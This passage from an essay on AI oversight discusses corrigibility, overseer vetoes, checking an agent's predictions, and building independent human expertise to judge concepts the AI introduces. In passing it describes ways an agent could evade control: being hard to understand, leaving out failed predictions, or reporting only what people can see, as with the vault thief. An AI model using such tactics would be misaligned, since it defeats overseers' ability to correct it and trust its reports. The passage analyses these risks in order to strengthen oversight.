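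Similarly, several people could learn the same subject from different teachers, with different examples, and see whether they reach the same conclusion. But Christiano and colleagues notice a weakness in their proposal. If people slowly went mad in every atmosphere except the ordinary one, the sane conclusion would be the unusual one, and the comparison would count against it. Physics lessons have this problem too. Most students got Scherr and colleagues' volcano question wrong after ordinary teaching, so a comparison across courses might have suggested that the special tutorials were misleading people about time.

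Physicists know the tutorials were right because relativity also passes tests that don't depend on anyone's lessons, such as comparing a clock flown in an aeroplane with one on the ground. Heidari and Mohseni want a similar check for AI, one that doesn't depend entirely on the systems it is checking.

One such check would be to have someone other than the learner judge the results. Christiano and colleagues similarly suggest that possible futures be judged by someone who does not live in them, so that an AI gains nothing by making the people there easy to please. Before the lessons, an overseer could write down what would count as success. A colleague who has not had the lessons could then assess the results.

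But the colleague can assess only what the old concepts can express. This makes manipulation harder, but a correct conclusion that makes sense only in the new concepts will fail the test. The trade-off seems hard to avoid completely. A judge may pick up the agent's mistakes along with the new concepts, but without those concepts may be unable to see what is right about the conclusion.

### What a deferring agent can do

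The agent can always accept the veto. AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down, even if it has incentives to resist. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, adds that people must be able to correct it or shut it down without abilities beyond their own. "I don't follow this" therefore has to be a sufficient reason for a veto. Otherwise, an agent could escape the veto by being hard to understand.

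When an action can wait, accepting a veto does little harm. Christiano and colleagues would be content with AI that mostly keeps people safe and preserves their options until they have worked out what they want, and they assume that this is fairly easy. If the vetoed action is a treatment for a spreading disease, people may die because of the delay, and Heidari and Mohseni concede that extreme urgency can justify putting speed before understanding. On their view, people would still make that decision. An agent that could declare an emergency itself would no longer be deferring to them.

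While the veto stands, the agent can offer predictions that the overseer can check. The most useful are those the overseer expects to fail. Suppose the overseer's view gives each predicted event a one in five chance of happening, while the agent's view gives it nine in ten. Each success then multiplies the odds in the agent's favour by 4.5, and four in a row multiply them by about 410. An overseer who began by giving the agent's view a 1% chance should now give it about 80%. The overseer needs no new concepts for this, but the predictions must be fairly chosen. If the agent leaves out the ones that fail, the calculation is worthless, so someone else should record every prediction in advance.

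The vault shows the limits of such a record. A human simulator goes wrong only where people can't check its answers, so a hundred correct answers about visible events give the owner little reason to trust its answer about an invisible theft. Rost similarly argues that people may reasonably follow an authority without understanding its reasons if it has a good record, but only while they can still judge that record for themselves.

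The owner can improve matters by making some hidden facts visible later. On random days, the owner could open the vault and ask a jeweller to test the stone. A reporter that described only what the camera made people believe would then sometimes fail, provided that the jeweller could tell a good fake from the real diamond. This is no use for an action that destroys the evidence, or for the question of whether an unfamiliar outcome is good. (If the conclusion is a theorem, a machine-checked proof would do the job, but few overseers are asked to approve theorems.)

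When predictions can't settle the matter, the agent can help other people learn the concept, so that they can examine it and explain it to the overseer. Heidari and Mohseni think relying on a human expert is acceptable partly because other people can question the expert and hold them responsible. They also say a community understands a result only if its members can explain it, challenge it, and continue the work without depending on one particular AI system. A coined word lets everyone talk about the concept but doesn't give them any of these abilities.

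People must first learn the concept from the agent, so their independence has to come from elsewhere. The agent and its developers should not choose them, pay them or set their tests. Some should have the job of finding faults, and their careers should not suffer if they conclude the agent is wrong. They should also apply the concept to problems the agent has never seen, and compare the results with what people can find by other means. Project LANA's study of Mochizuki's proof had some of these features. The project's members learned the theory from one of his colleagues, restated it in simpler terms, and said openly where they could not follow it.

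Several people can agree on a conclusion without providing independent checks on it. Rost argues that when an AI is far more capable than its overseers, safeguards that used to work separately begin to fail together, because they all depend on the same human ability to judge what the AI is doing. For example, five experts who took the same lessons could all make the same mistake. It would be better if some of them worked from the agent's raw results and tried to develop their own explanation.

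This is by far the slowest option. The LANA team spent more than a year on one disputed step, and physics students need a term or more to learn a concept that teachers already know how to teach. Heidari and Mohseni suggest recording a result in the meantime as verified but not yet understood, and giving priority to explaining it. Society could then use a tested treatment while people were still working out why it works.

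But someone needs the time and training to do that work. Jeannot fears that universities will take on fewer doctoral students if an AI can do in hours what a student does in three years. At first, universities would get more results for the same money. Later, fewer people would be able to spend years learning an agent's concept and then tell its overseer that the concept was wrong.
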